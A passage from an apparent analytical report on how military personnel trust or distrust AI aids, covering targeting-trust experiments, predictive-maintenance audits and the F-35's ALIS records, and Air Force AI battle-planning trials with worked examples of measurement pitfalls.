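Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied a decision closer to combat in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence about a target that comes from either an AI or human analysts. The team wanted to know whether personnel would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or trust it less because of its limitations and doubts about who would answer for its mistakes.

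The Israeli personnel trusted AI less than they trusted human intelligence officers. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from an officer, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

Giving participants more detail about the intelligence narrowed the gap, though accounts differ on how much. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), says such explanations reduce the aversion, while Shereshevsky's summary says they eliminated the gap. Both could be true if a small gap remained that the experiment could not detect.

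#### Whether approving a strike measures over-reliance

Over-reliance depends on how accurate the output is, and a rate of approval does not include that information. Suppose a strike on a valid target does an amount of good B, a strike on a mistaken target does an amount of harm H, and q is the probability that the target is valid. Leaving aside harm to bystanders, approving is better than refusing when

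q > H / (H + B)

If a mistaken strike does nine times as much harm as a valid one does good, people should approve only when they are more than 90% sure. Suppose human officers' targets are valid 95% of the time and the AI's are valid 85% of the time. Participants who approved the officers' targets and refused the AI's would then be showing calibrated reliance. If the AI's targets were valid 97% of the time, the same choices would show algorithm aversion.

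The results count against one version of the worry about over-reliance, that soldiers will approve a strike more readily because a computer recommended it. They do not show how many bad targets soldiers would approve. A soldier who approved nearly every target from either source would be over-relying on both, but the comparison would show no difference.

More approvals after added detail are an improvement only if the detail helps people tell valid targets from mistaken ones. In the spacecraft and medical trials, explanations sometimes made people trust an AI more without making them better judges of it. According to the abstract, the detail led to "more thoughtful evaluations", which is encouraging. A stronger test would include targets known to be invalid and compare how often participants approve them with and without the detail.

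#### Targeting outside the laboratory

Early press reports suggested that operators of Lavender, an AI system Israel has used to identify suspected combatants in Gaza, had only seconds to review each target. *What is Human in Judgment?* says that those reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted. If so, an operator could check every target as instructed and still approve many mistakes, because a commander had already decided how much uncertainty to accept. Similarly, much of the over-reliance in the Patriot case came from the Army's instructions.

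The volume of targets may matter more than any bias in a single decision. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Shereshevsky's concern, which the essay makes clear is theoretical, is that this allows far more destruction even when every target is lawful. The same staff would also have less than a hundredth of the time to check each target, so an officer who examines one carefully in an experiment may be unable to do so fifty times a day.

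War on the Rocks (2026) warns that a system may filter out the alternatives and show the commander only a single "best" target. Experiments in which people see one target and can only approve or refuse it cannot detect this problem, because even a perfectly sceptical participant has no way to point out that a better option is missing. War on the Rocks proposes that doctrine require such systems to show competing explanations, other targets or their own uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

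### Stated trust and an Australian test

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust an AI that helps senior leaders make strategic decisions. In this conjoint experiment, the officers judged descriptions of hypothetical systems whose features varied at random, which let Lushenko estimate how much each feature mattered.

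The officers trusted an AI more if it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, stayed partly under human control and was subject to oversight, especially by international bodies. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. Lushenko argues that these findings contradict earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

Stated trust is weak evidence of what people do, though. In the Berlin spacecraft experiments, students who had seen the aid make a mistake kept checking it more carefully even after their trust had recovered. Conversely, an officer could give sensible conditions for trusting an AI when surveyed, but stop checking it on a busy day. Lushenko notes that people's trust in a new technology can partly reflect what they think others expect of them, and that this pressure is probably strong in the military.

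The preference for oversight could lead officers to check a tool's output less, if outside supervision makes them trust it more. That is reasonable only if the supervisors would catch the errors that the officers no longer look for.

A study for the Australian Army Research Centre tested whether AI that interprets battlefield images would change people's ethical decisions. After a pilot study, the researchers ran a more controlled version using choice modelling, which infers what matters to people from the options they choose, and gave participants an open-ended questionnaire immediately afterwards. The AI's input made "no detectable difference" to the decisions, for better or worse. The researchers think this was because participants were confident in what they could see for themselves.

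They warn against concluding that such tools will have no effect in real battles. They also point out that most research in this area assumes people will give an AI's information at least some weight, and their result is a reason to test that assumption for each tool. If people ignore the output, they can show neither over-reliance nor algorithm aversion, but the army also gains nothing by buying the tool.

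On the current evidence, soldiers do not automatically defer to an unfamiliar AI system. The experiments tested only short sessions with such systems, and the habit of accepting output without checking it may take months of mostly correct output to form. The critics could therefore still be right about soldiers who have used a system every day for two years. Participants also knew that researchers were studying them, and soldiers asked about AI and civilian deaths during a public controversy may answer more cautiously than they would act.

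### What carries over to supply decisions

All of these experiments concerned aircraft identification, strikes, strategy or ethical choices in battle, and none tested a supply officer using a forecast. Some of the results probably apply to supply officers, but the reassuring results apply least.

The Israeli personnel were most reluctant to rely on the AI when a strike threatened many civilians, and the war-college officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal. Supply officers are likely to resist an AI less than the people in these experiments did, because a forecast for a helicopter's fuel pump involves no strike and looks like routine paperwork. A wrong forecast can still cause a large loss if it grounds helicopters during an operation, but the officer who approves it does not see that loss on the screen.

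Supply officers are also in a worse position than the cadets to disagree with the AI. The cadets could look at the aircraft, and they gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Someone planning next month's deliveries usually sees the forecast first and can't directly inspect the pumps for wear. Participants in the survey of 9,000 people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where the picture hid a feature completely. The effect is small, but it fits the general pattern that people rely more on advice they can't check.

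One fairly simple remedy follows from the design of the West Point experiment. A depot could ask officers to write down a rough estimate for the most important parts before they open the forecast, then look more closely at any part where the two numbers differ widely. This would not work for thousands of minor items, and an officer who knows nothing about a part would only be guessing, as the civilians were with the aircraft.

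The cadets' response to claims about testing probably carries over too. A supply officer who reads that a forecasting tool has been extensively tested will be more inclined to follow it, and usually should be. But the claim can be true and still mislead if the unit now works in conditions that differ from those of the tests. The description of a tool should therefore include the test conditions.

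Algorithm aversion may save lives in targeting but could be expensive in supply work. If an officer refuses a strike, nothing happens immediately, and that is often the safer mistake. If a supply officer refuses a correct forecast, a unit may run out of parts. In the earlier invented example, a correct forecast is worth €1,000 and a wrong one does €3,000 of damage. If forecasts are right 95% of the time, following all of them gains an average of 0.95 × €1,000 − 0.05 × €3,000 = €800 per forecast. An officer who rejected every forecast out of caution would forgo that average gain each time.

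The most serious gap is that no experiment described here has tested whether soldiers notice problems an aid leaves out, such as a failing part missing from a forecast. The cadets could change an answer only after receiving advice, and the Israeli personnel judged targets that an AI or an analyst had already picked out. A supply officer with a list of pumps likely to fail has no prompt to consider a pump that the list omits. In Skitka's flight simulator, students who had an aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students who worked without one.

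## Predictive maintenance and the F-35's logistics records

A forecasting model can give a supply officer a list of pumps likely to fail, but replacing those pumps makes it harder to find out whether the model was right, because mechanics never learn how long a working pump would have lasted. The US armed services have had a policy of using predictive maintenance since 2002, but most still lack the measurements to show how well it works. The F-35 fighter's logistics software caused a different problem. Its users knew that many of its warnings were wrong but still lost time and flights because of them.

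### How a model forecasts a failure

The simplest forecast uses only repair records. Suppose 800 fuel pumps have reached 500 flying hours, and 40 of them failed in the next thirty. A pump now at 500 hours then has a 5% chance of failing in the next thirty. In general, if F(t) is the share of pumps that fail by age t, the chance that a working pump of age t fails within the next h hours is

[F(t + h) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

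Sensor readings make the estimate more precise. If 50 of the 800 pumps showed a drop in fuel pressure at 500 hours, and 25 of those failed within thirty hours, a pump with the same drop has a 50% chance of failing in that time, compared with 2% for a pump without it. A machine-learning model does this with many readings at once, using past cases with known outcomes.

The software then compares the estimate with a threshold and sends a prompt to a maintenance dashboard. A mechanic can inspect the part, order a spare, replace the part or leave it alone. Removed parts that are worth repairing go to a depot for overhaul.

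When mechanics remove a part that still works, its record in the training data shows only that it lasted at least that long. If the software counts these removals as failures, it will underestimate how long parts last and list more of them for replacement. Mechanics who follow the list would then remove more parts early, and the software would count those removals as failures too.

### What the auditors found

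Two audits in 2022 examined the services' progress on predictive maintenance. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (June 2022) was originally meant to examine whether predictive maintenance met its goals for cost and availability. The Inspector General, the Defense Department's internal watchdog, dropped that aim after learning that the services had not fully implemented predictive maintenance on any weapon system, meaning that no service regularly replaced parts based on forecasts outside a test or pilot.

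The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Military Readiness* in December 2022. The report found that the Army had equipped all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters with predictive maintenance technology, but that some Army officials still considered it somewhat experimental.

Each service offered some training, but none had a comprehensive curriculum for everyone involved. Army officials told the inspector general that so few systems could make predictions that instructors would be teaching "theory of operation". A Navy official rejected the call for more training, saying that courses already existed. The auditors replied that some of those courses were unfinished or optional.

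Many maintainers distrusted the forecasts. An Air Force official said maintainers were not always comfortable replacing a working part on computer data alone. During the Navy's first shipboard trial, on the destroyer USS Mason, the crew did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. For a second trial, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts. Because the Navy made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the increase came from better forecasts. Coaching alone could also have made the crew follow wrong prompts more often.

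Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reports that false alerts also strain trust in these systems in civil aviation, and that repair firms are adjusting how they balance accuracy against risk.

GAO made 16 recommendations in 2022, one of each kind to each of four services. In January 2026, GAO listed their status as follows:

| Recommendation to each service | Implemented | Open |
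|---|---|---|
| Put one body in charge | 4 | 0 |
| Write an implementation plan | 3 | 1 |
| Set measurable goals | 1 | 3 |
| Monitor and report results | 1 | 3 |

The services have mostly finished organising predictive maintenance, but GAO is satisfied only with how the Navy measures it. The Army expected it might develop its measures in 2027.

A badly chosen measure can also make a poor model look useful. In its pilot projects, the Navy aimed to cut reactive maintenance, meaning repairs made after a failure, to 20% of all maintenance on the F/A-18 fighter. Suppose a squadron does 100 jobs, of which 40 are reactive. If a poor model then prompts 100 needless replacements, the reactive share falls from 40% to 20% (40 jobs out of 200), although just as many parts fail. The Navy has since adopted better measures, including the average time between failures and the hours of unscheduled work per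 flying hour. Needless replacements would not improve either of these much.

### Why early removal hides the answer

A mechanic who replaces a pump because it was forecast to fail does not find out whether the forecast was right, as he soon would have by leaving the pump in place. The aircraft flies on without a pump failure, but it would have done so even if the old pump had been sound. A unit that follows every forecast will therefore see a record that looks perfect. Satellite engineers learn to dismiss alerts because they investigate them and find nothing, but mechanics who replace parts without inspecting them further don't discover false alarms this way.

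*How AI Is Helping the Military Predict Failures* (2025), a Military.com article, reports a software executive's view that commanders come to trust a tool when they see its recommendations work out in the field. But a wrong recommendation to remove a part early also appears to work out, because the part is replaced before anyone can see whether it would have failed.

This makes the reported successes hard to evaluate. The Army credits predictive maintenance with avoiding four serious aircraft accidents. In another case, sensors on an Apache detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours. The commander responsible said that this "may have" prevented a crash, which is as much as anyone can claim. The Navy and Marine Corps estimate that they avoided 29 emergency landings by H-1 helicopters. That estimate has better support because some of the replaced bearings were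 cracked or contaminated, though a cracked bearing may still last many hours.

The evidence from the F/A-18 is different because the outcome is visible. Episodes in which the crew suffered problems such as lack of oxygen rose from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017 across several versions of the aircraft. The Navy says they fell by about 80% after it introduced a predictive tool in 2019. But there was no comparison group, and other changes in the same years could explain part of the fall.

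Removals were also hard to trace because, in 2022, the Defense Department had no standard supply code for parts that mechanics had removed because of a forecast, before they failed. A depot could mistake a worn pump for a sound one, and nobody could easily collect the removed parts for study. The Air Force counted its forecast removals each month, but the count did not show how many were necessary. The department agreed to create a standard way of marking these parts.

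### Testing 100 removals

Suppose that over six months a model lists 100 fuel pumps as likely to fail within thirty flying hours, and mechanics replace them all. The table shows what would have happened if they had left every pump in place, which nobody would know in practice.

| Pumps left in place | Number |
|---|---|
| Listed, and failed within thirty hours | 22 |
| Listed, and failed later in the six months | 8 |
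| Listed, and still working after six months | 70 |
| Not listed, but failed | 8 |

The maintenance log records only 100 early replacements and 8 failures, and it would look the same whether all 100 replaced pumps had been about to fail or none had.

#### Bench inspection

A depot could take the removed pumps apart. If it found serious wear in 60 of them, the other 40 were probably sound. But counting all 60 as correct predictions would overstate the model's success, because 30 of the worn pumps would have lasted the full six months. Bench tests can also miss faults that appear only under the heat and vibration of flight.

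Inspectors who know that a pump was removed because of a forecast may look harder for damage. The depot can avoid this by mixing in pumps of the same age that the model didn't flag and that mechanics removed on the ordinary schedule. If inspectors find serious wear in 60% of the flagged pumps and 20% of the others, the model picks out worn pumps three times as often as age alone would.

GAO repeats one airline's claim that its maintenance prompts are valid more than 95% of the time. That figure means little without a definition of "valid", because a prompt for a worn pump could count as valid even if the pump would have lasted another year.

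#### A comparison group

The service could instead divide a larger fleet at random and use the forecasts on only half of the aircraft. On the other half, mechanics would replace pumps when they were due under the old schedule or when they failed. If the half using forecasts has the 100 removals and 8 failures, and the other half has 38 failures, the forecasts prevented about 30 failures.

With counts this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 43. The comparison also does not identify the 30 pumps or show whether they would have failed within 30 hours. But it captures side effects that a bench test cannot, such as mistakes during the extra repairs and shortages of spares. Maintenance officials told GAO that predictive maintenance may raise demand for parts at first.

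This figure also determines whether the forecasts are worth using. Suppose preventing a failure in service saves €5,000 and a needless replacement costs €2,000. A team that counted all 60 worn pumps as prevented failures would calculate a gain of €220,000. With 30 prevented failures and 70 needless replacements, the gain is only €10,000. The forecasts break even when about 29 removals in 100 prevent a failure.

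#### Forecasts recorded but not acted on

The third option is shadow mode, which an ESA project plans to use for its clock predictions. Here, the team would keep the old schedule and save the forecasts in a file that mechanics can't open, because a mechanic who knew which pumps were listed would probably inspect those first. After six months, the team opens the file and can fill in the whole table. Of the 100 forecasts, 22 were right about the thirty hours, and the model had listed 30 of the 38 pumps that failed. Of the three methods, only this one measures both figures directly.

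However, it also lets 30 listed pumps fail in service. That may be acceptable for a part with a backup, or one whose failure only delays a truck, but not for a helicopter's gearbox. A service could reduce the harm by leaving in place only 10 of the 100 listed pumps, chosen at random. Two of them would probably fail, but 2 failures in 10 are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

Buyers need both figures because "accuracy" can be misleading. If 2 pumps in 100 fail during the forecast period, a model that always predicts "no failure" is 98% accurate but misses every failure. The US Marine Corps chose a contractor in October 2026 to develop forecasting tools for its aircraft and has planned a trial in Arizona. According to *Οι Αμερικανοί πεζοναύτες επιστρατεύουν την AI*, a Greek news report from Gazzetta.gr, Lieutenant General William Swan had earlier cited nearly 90% accuracy as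 the benchmark for a useful tool. According to the report, this is not a confirmed result for the new system.

### The F-35's electronic records

People have good reason to distrust the F-35's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) but still have to use it. ALIS combines maintenance, supply, training and mission planning in more than 65 applications. The original plan included data for predicting faults, but ALIS is mainly a records system, and its best-documented failures did not involve AI.

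Many F-35 parts have an electronic record that tracks, among other things, how much longer the part may stay in use. Under the programme's rules, an aircraft is ready to fly only when ALIS holds the record of every installed part that needs one. If a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the aircraft should not fly.

For GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), auditors visited five US bases that fly the F-35. Users at all five said records were frequently wrong, corrupt or missing. ALIS often signalled that an aircraft should not fly even though maintainers knew they had installed the right parts correctly. One base had between 0 and 400 such problems a week over six months in 2019. Many parts arrived without records. The inspector general had found that 213 of 263 spare parts delivered to one base in June 2018 had none.

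Users said ALIS had improved in the previous five years, mainly in speed. But at all five bases they kept their own records of information that ALIS should have held, because they did not always trust its data. One base estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three to five people. Another had assigned 20 people full-time to follow up on ALIS problems.

#### Commanders' overrides

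Squadron leaders could decide to fly an aircraft despite the signal. Users at one base said this commonly happened with more than 20 bad or missing records on a single aircraft. Practice varied by base and type of part. One commander generally required maintainers to fix the data first, but said the squadron would fly in a war without waiting for the fixes.

In most of these overrides, the maintainers had better evidence than the software because they had installed the parts themselves and could check them, so the overrides were not algorithm aversion. An override is less safe when the missing record was the only reliable source for how much life a part had left. A mechanic can look at a part and confirm that it is the right one, but usually can't tell how many hours it has flown.

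Distrusting each individual warning may be reasonable, but ignoring many of them can create a serious risk. If only 1 record warning in 500 pointed to a real problem, ignoring one would almost always be harmless. But an aircraft with 20 warnings would have about a 4% chance of at least one real problem, and a base that ignored 400 warnings a week would miss at least one real problem in slightly more than half of weeks. Users told GAO they worried that a squadron used to ignoring ALIS could dismiss a warning about a genuine fault. They also worried about overlooking a critical item in the spreadsheets they kept because ALIS was unreliable.

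Following the warnings also took aircraft out of service. One base reported that unresolved ALIS problems, mainly with parts records, kept its aircraft on the ground for 9,262 hours in a year, or 9% of the possible total. The base seems to have counted every hour of the year as possible, so the loss equals one aircraft out of about twelve grounded all year. Two other bases reported smaller losses of 2% and 0.5%, but those figures omit flights commanders approved despite a warning and time maintainers spent on workarounds.

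The F-35 programme could not calculate the cost for the whole fleet because it recorded these groundings as supply or maintenance problems, which hid the role of ALIS. GAO had recommended performance measures for ALIS in 2014, but the department still had none in 2019. Testers checked whether each version worked better than the last, but had no standard for how well it should work. Without an agreed measure, a service also can't tell whether people are right to distrust the forecasts.

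#### From ALIS to ODIN

The Defense Department decided to replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN. *ВМС на САЩ ще преработят изцяло планирането на мисиите на F-35*, a Bulgarian news report from Dnes.bg, describes ODIN as a more modern, cloud-based design and says mission planning has continued to develop separately. *Toward an AI-Powered Logistics Grid for Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul* (Gebhardt, 2026) says spending on ALIS since 2010 totals $2.4 billion and that poor data and usability forced a complete redesign. Gebhardt works for a company that sells defence software, and the paper argues for buying more AI, but its account of the data problems matches GAO's.

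New software can make records easier to find and correct, and can remove the conflicting databases within ALIS. But it can't supply a record that never arrived with the part. If four in five spares still came without records, ODIN's users would have to ground the aircraft, accept the missing record or rely on a person's word, as ALIS's users did.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. The decline is weak evidence about ODIN, because shortages of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors also keep aircraft on the ground.

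### Whether maintainers over-rely on these tools

None of these audits and reports measures over-reliance. They don't count the wrong forecasts that maintainers followed, or the faults that maintainers missed because the software raised no alert. Most of the behaviour they describe is distrust, which was at least partly justified on the F-35 and the USS Mason.

That is only mildly reassuring, because the services rarely replaced parts based on forecasts in 2022, so maintainers had few chances to over-rely on them. The danger may be greater when forecasts help decide which work to skip. The Navy used predictive maintenance to adjust the service intervals of H-1 main rotor gearboxes and other components, and estimated that this avoided $100 million in costs over five years. When a service extends an interval, its crews depend on the analysis being right about parts that have triggered no alarm,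 and an omission error involving a rotor gearbox could kill them. Officials told GAO that personnel must be sure of the analysis before they extend an interval.

The repair records that train these models are also starting to pass through AI tools. Lawrence (2026), in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*, describes an Army pilot of AIAM, a tool that soldiers can use to find repair references and record faults for supervisors to vet. If supervisors logged how often they corrected an entry, the Army would have a rough measure of the errors that soldiers let through. This would work only if supervisors read the entries, since one who approved everything unread would log no corrections.

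## AI-written plans and forecasts in military supply

Military staffs now use AI to help write supply plans. A plan combines dozens of estimates, such as how much fuel each truck burns and when a bridge closes, and a single wrong one can make the whole plan unworkable. A part-failure forecast, by comparison, gives a supply officer one estimate to accept or reject. Some of the best-documented comparisons between AI and human planners come from US Air Force experiments in 2025, which concerned air operations but tested plans against the same kinds of limits that supply plans face.

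### What supply staffs use AI for

All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations around the world, use the Maven Smart System to analyse intelligence and operations data. Staffs now also use it for logistics, readiness, supply-chain and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). In the Pacific, the Army's 8th Theater Sustainment Command uses AI to estimate demand and decide which supplies to store near the units that will need them, its commander said in Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (2026).

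Konkel (2026), in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, reports that nearly 200 AI bots already run autonomously at the agency, which supplies the armed services. Mahoney (2026), in *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*, reports that seven months before Konkel's report the agency's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, said that AI was not yet completely trustworthy and should enable decisions, not make them. Whether the bots fit that principle depends on their work, because a bot that places orders makes decisions, while one that fills in forms unattended decides very little.

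A few Marine units use Manifest, a tool made by Tagup that matches supplies and suppliers to expected needs. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reports that the Marines are now testing it for the whole Pacific theatre, where it would compare courses of action (proposed ways of carrying out a mission) by readiness, cost and risk. Tagup, which sells the tool, says Manifest cut purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25% with no loss of readiness, but the lower spending is a benefit only if units did not run short.

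Other tools are still prototypes. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, is paying for several versions of a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool to forecast needs and compare supply plans. Two of the suppliers are ASI and Watchtower Labs (Jamison, *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts*, 2026). A third, Gallatin AI (2026), announced that its Navigator software would recommend supply and movement plans to the US Army in Europe and Africa. Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026) reports that trials will run until at least March 2027.

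The Thunderforge prototype is meant to draft operations plans and orders and then wargame them (DefenseScoop, 2025). The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* lists it among aids for supply planning, and also describes AI that chooses delivery routes using threat reports, terrain and weather. COA-GPT, an Army laboratory's experimental system, is meant to cut the time needed to plan operations from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

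### The Air Force's planning experiments

In DASH 2, part of the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming series, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks in summer 2025 to build tools that choose the best available weapon for a given target. DASH 3, held that autumn, covered broader problems. Crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had an hour to plan responses to events such as a disabled Navy ship adrift or damage to an airbase that forced its aircraft to land elsewhere.

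| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools' speed | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Plans in under a minute |
| Human speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| AI plans judged valid | 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool |
| Human plans judged valid | No figure, but "on par" with the tools | 48% |

#### Two accounts of DASH 2

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project, gave the DASH 2 speeds in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He added that not all of the tools' plans would work and that their errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, his example was a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

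The official account is more positive. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the tools were as accurate as people, and that in one case changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

Both accounts could be true. If the human crews also got about three choices in ten wrong, a tool that matched them would still have produced many unworkable plans. A press officer could then truthfully report that the software did no worse than people, but a general who has to act on the plans would care about the remaining errors.

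A long list of options can offer less protection than the 70% figure suggests, because many of them may share the same flaw. If one change would have cut the invalid share from 30% to under 10%, a single flaw caused more than two-thirds of that tool's errors. Ten options with independent 30% chances of failing would all fail about six times in a million. But if the software ignores cloud, every option that relies on an infrared sensor fails on the same cloudy day, and a commander gains nothing by switching from one to another.

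AI tools can produce more options than a person could read. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At a minute each, a person would need five hours to read the solutions to one problem.

#### What the 97% in DASH 3 covers

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* presents the difference between 97% and 48% as a dramatic improvement. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, heavily qualified that comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

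The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Participants worked on unclassified imitations of their usual networks and had to remember about 20 pages of new material. One had only two years' training. The 48% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often experienced planners get familiar work right.

The 97% figure is for the best tool, whose developers had cleaned the briefing data beforehand, adjusting every spreadsheet and rewriting the narrative parts. A supply unit whose parts records are often missing or corrupt, as the F-35's were, could not expect the same result. Ohlund also said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. A tool that did each step correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all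 13 right only about two-thirds of the time (0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67).

DASH 3 may not have tested the kind of error Claude described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Henley reports that the team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant AI output, but 3% of even the best tool's plans were still unworkable.

Breaking Defense attributes the evaluation of the plans to the Air Force but does not name the judges. Neither Breaking Defense nor Henley reports how many plans the judges scored, what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Knowing this could have biased them for or against the software's plans.

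Even with these doubts, a DASH 3 participant who threw away the best tool's plan and started again would probably have done worse. But the experiment did not measure over-reliance, which would require counting the unworkable plans that crews accepted. The accounts do not report that number. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools because some of their plans were "about 80% solutions". Trusting such plans is reasonable as long as crews finish them, but it is dangerous for crews to stop noticing what is missing.

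The Air Force has continued the experiments, but reports still emphasize speed. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, quotes Ohlund, who described "a significant acceleration" in a larger test in May while the data were still being analyzed. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later test that also collected data on the crews' workload.

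### A convoy plan that fails on fuel

Supply plans have the same weakness as the infrared weapon in cloud. In an invented example, an AI tool plans for ten trucks to take 78 pallets to a base 300 km away and return. The first 240 km are paved and the last 60 km are a rough track. The base has no fuel to spare. The convoy leaves at 05:00 and must cross a bridge 200 km along the route before the bridge closes at 10:30.

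| Item | The plan's calculation | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 78 pallets | 10 trucks × 8 = 80 | Fits |
| Timing | 200 km ÷ 40 km/h = 5 hours, so 10:00 | 10:30 | In time |
| Weight on the bridge | 18 tonnes per truck | 20 tonnes | Fits |
| Fuel per truck | 600 km × 0.5 litres = 300 litres | 320-litre tank | Fits |

Every line is complete and every sum is right, but the plan fails. A truck burns 0.5 litres per kilometre on a paved road and 0.8 on the track. The round trip includes 480 km of road and 120 km of track, so each truck needs

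480 × 0.5 + 120 × 0.8 = 336 litres

That is 16 litres more than the tank holds. All ten trucks would deliver their loads and then stop 32 km short of home.

To find the error, the planner has to ask whether 0.5 litres applies to the whole route, which requires knowing about the track and about trucks. Redoing the plan's sums would not reveal it, and a second piece of software might not either. Gallatin's partner Scale AI will supply a tool to validate Navigator's plans, but if both tools took the 0.5 from the same table, neither would flag the error.

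The obvious fix, a 45-minute refuelling stop before the bridge, would bring the convoy there at 10:45, after the bridge had closed. Carrying two 20-litre cans on each truck would work, leaving 24 litres to spare and adding less than 50 kg. A planner who corrects one line of an AI's plan therefore has to recheck the others.

Spot checks often miss this kind of error. If a plan has 20 such constraints and one is wrong, a planner who checks three at random has a 15% chance of finding it. Checking the constraints with the smallest margins first is better. Here, pallets had 2.5% to spare and fuel 6%, so the planner would check fuel second.

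### Forecasting which trucks will break down

AI could also help choose which trucks to use. In *Sustainment Proactivity*, a prize-winning article, Army logistics officer Thierfeldt (2026) tested a simple model on 120 invented truck journeys. The model estimated the chance of a breakdown from each truck's age, load, time since service, terrain and temperature, and raised an alert when the chance reached 25%.

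The article lists the model's accuracy as 75%, with 22% of its alerts correct and 50% of breakdowns found. But by the article's own counts, the model correctly cleared 90 trucks, raised 15 false alarms, missed 8 breakdowns and caught 7. Those counts give an accuracy of 81%, with 32% of alerts correct and 47% of breakdowns found. The article reads smoothly, but a planner could find the mismatch by recalculating the percentages.

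Neither accuracy figure is impressive, because a model that never raised an alert would have been right 87.5% of the time. The forecast could still help sort trucks. In these data, 32% of the flagged trucks broke down, compared with 8% of the others. A commander sending 40 trucks would expect about five breakdowns if the trucks were picked at random and about three if none had been flagged. Thierfeldt suggests using the trucks least likely to fail for the most critical missions, and these data support that.

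The results do not support treating an unflagged truck as safe, since more than half of the breakdowns happened to unflagged trucks. They come from synthetic data, so real trucks could behave quite differently, and the article does not describe testing the model on journeys it had not learned from.

### When a planner should change a forecast

Supply officers also change AI forecasts, and a change can be a sound correction or a case of algorithm aversion. Suppose software forecasts that a unit will need 100 oil filters next month, and an officer who knows about a coming exercise raises this to 130. If the unit needs 120, the officer's forecast is off by 10 and the software's by 20. If it needs 110, the officer has made the forecast worse. In general, changing a forecast F to A reduces the error only when actual demand falls on A's side of the midpoint, (F + A) / 2.

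Small changes therefore deserve little time. Raising a forecast from 100 filters to 104 can reduce the error by at most four filters. A large change can remove or add much more error, so it needs a specific reason, such as an exercise missing from the software's data.

An officer may also order more than the forecast without distrusting it at all. Suppose each filter the unit lacks costs €900 in lost work and each one left over costs €100. The cheapest order is then the number that covers demand with probability

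900 / (900 + 100) = 90%

If demand averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 20 and follows a normal distribution, an order of about 126 will cover demand 90 percent of the time. An officer who orders 126 against a forecast of 100 to reach that level is using the forecast correctly. But if the software has already added this margin and recommends 126, an officer who adds another 26 is ordering units that will mostly go unused. The screen must show whether the number is expected demand or a recommended order.

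Depots can judge an officer's changes to a forecast only if they record the original forecast, the officer's figure and what units requested. Deliveries are a poor substitute for requests. If a depot stocks 100 filters because the forecast was 100 and hands out all 100, the forecast looks perfect, even if 30 requests went unfilled. The Defense Logistics Agency set a target of 85% "planned support accuracy" by September 2026, according to DVIDS's *DLA Troop Support begins journey to predictive data with AI integration* (2026). Such a target can mislead if it does not count unfilled requests.

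Such records would show whether officers' changes help, but not how many flawed plans officers approve. A test that mixes sound and flawed outputs, like the one suggested for satellite engineers, could measure that.

### Speed and its price

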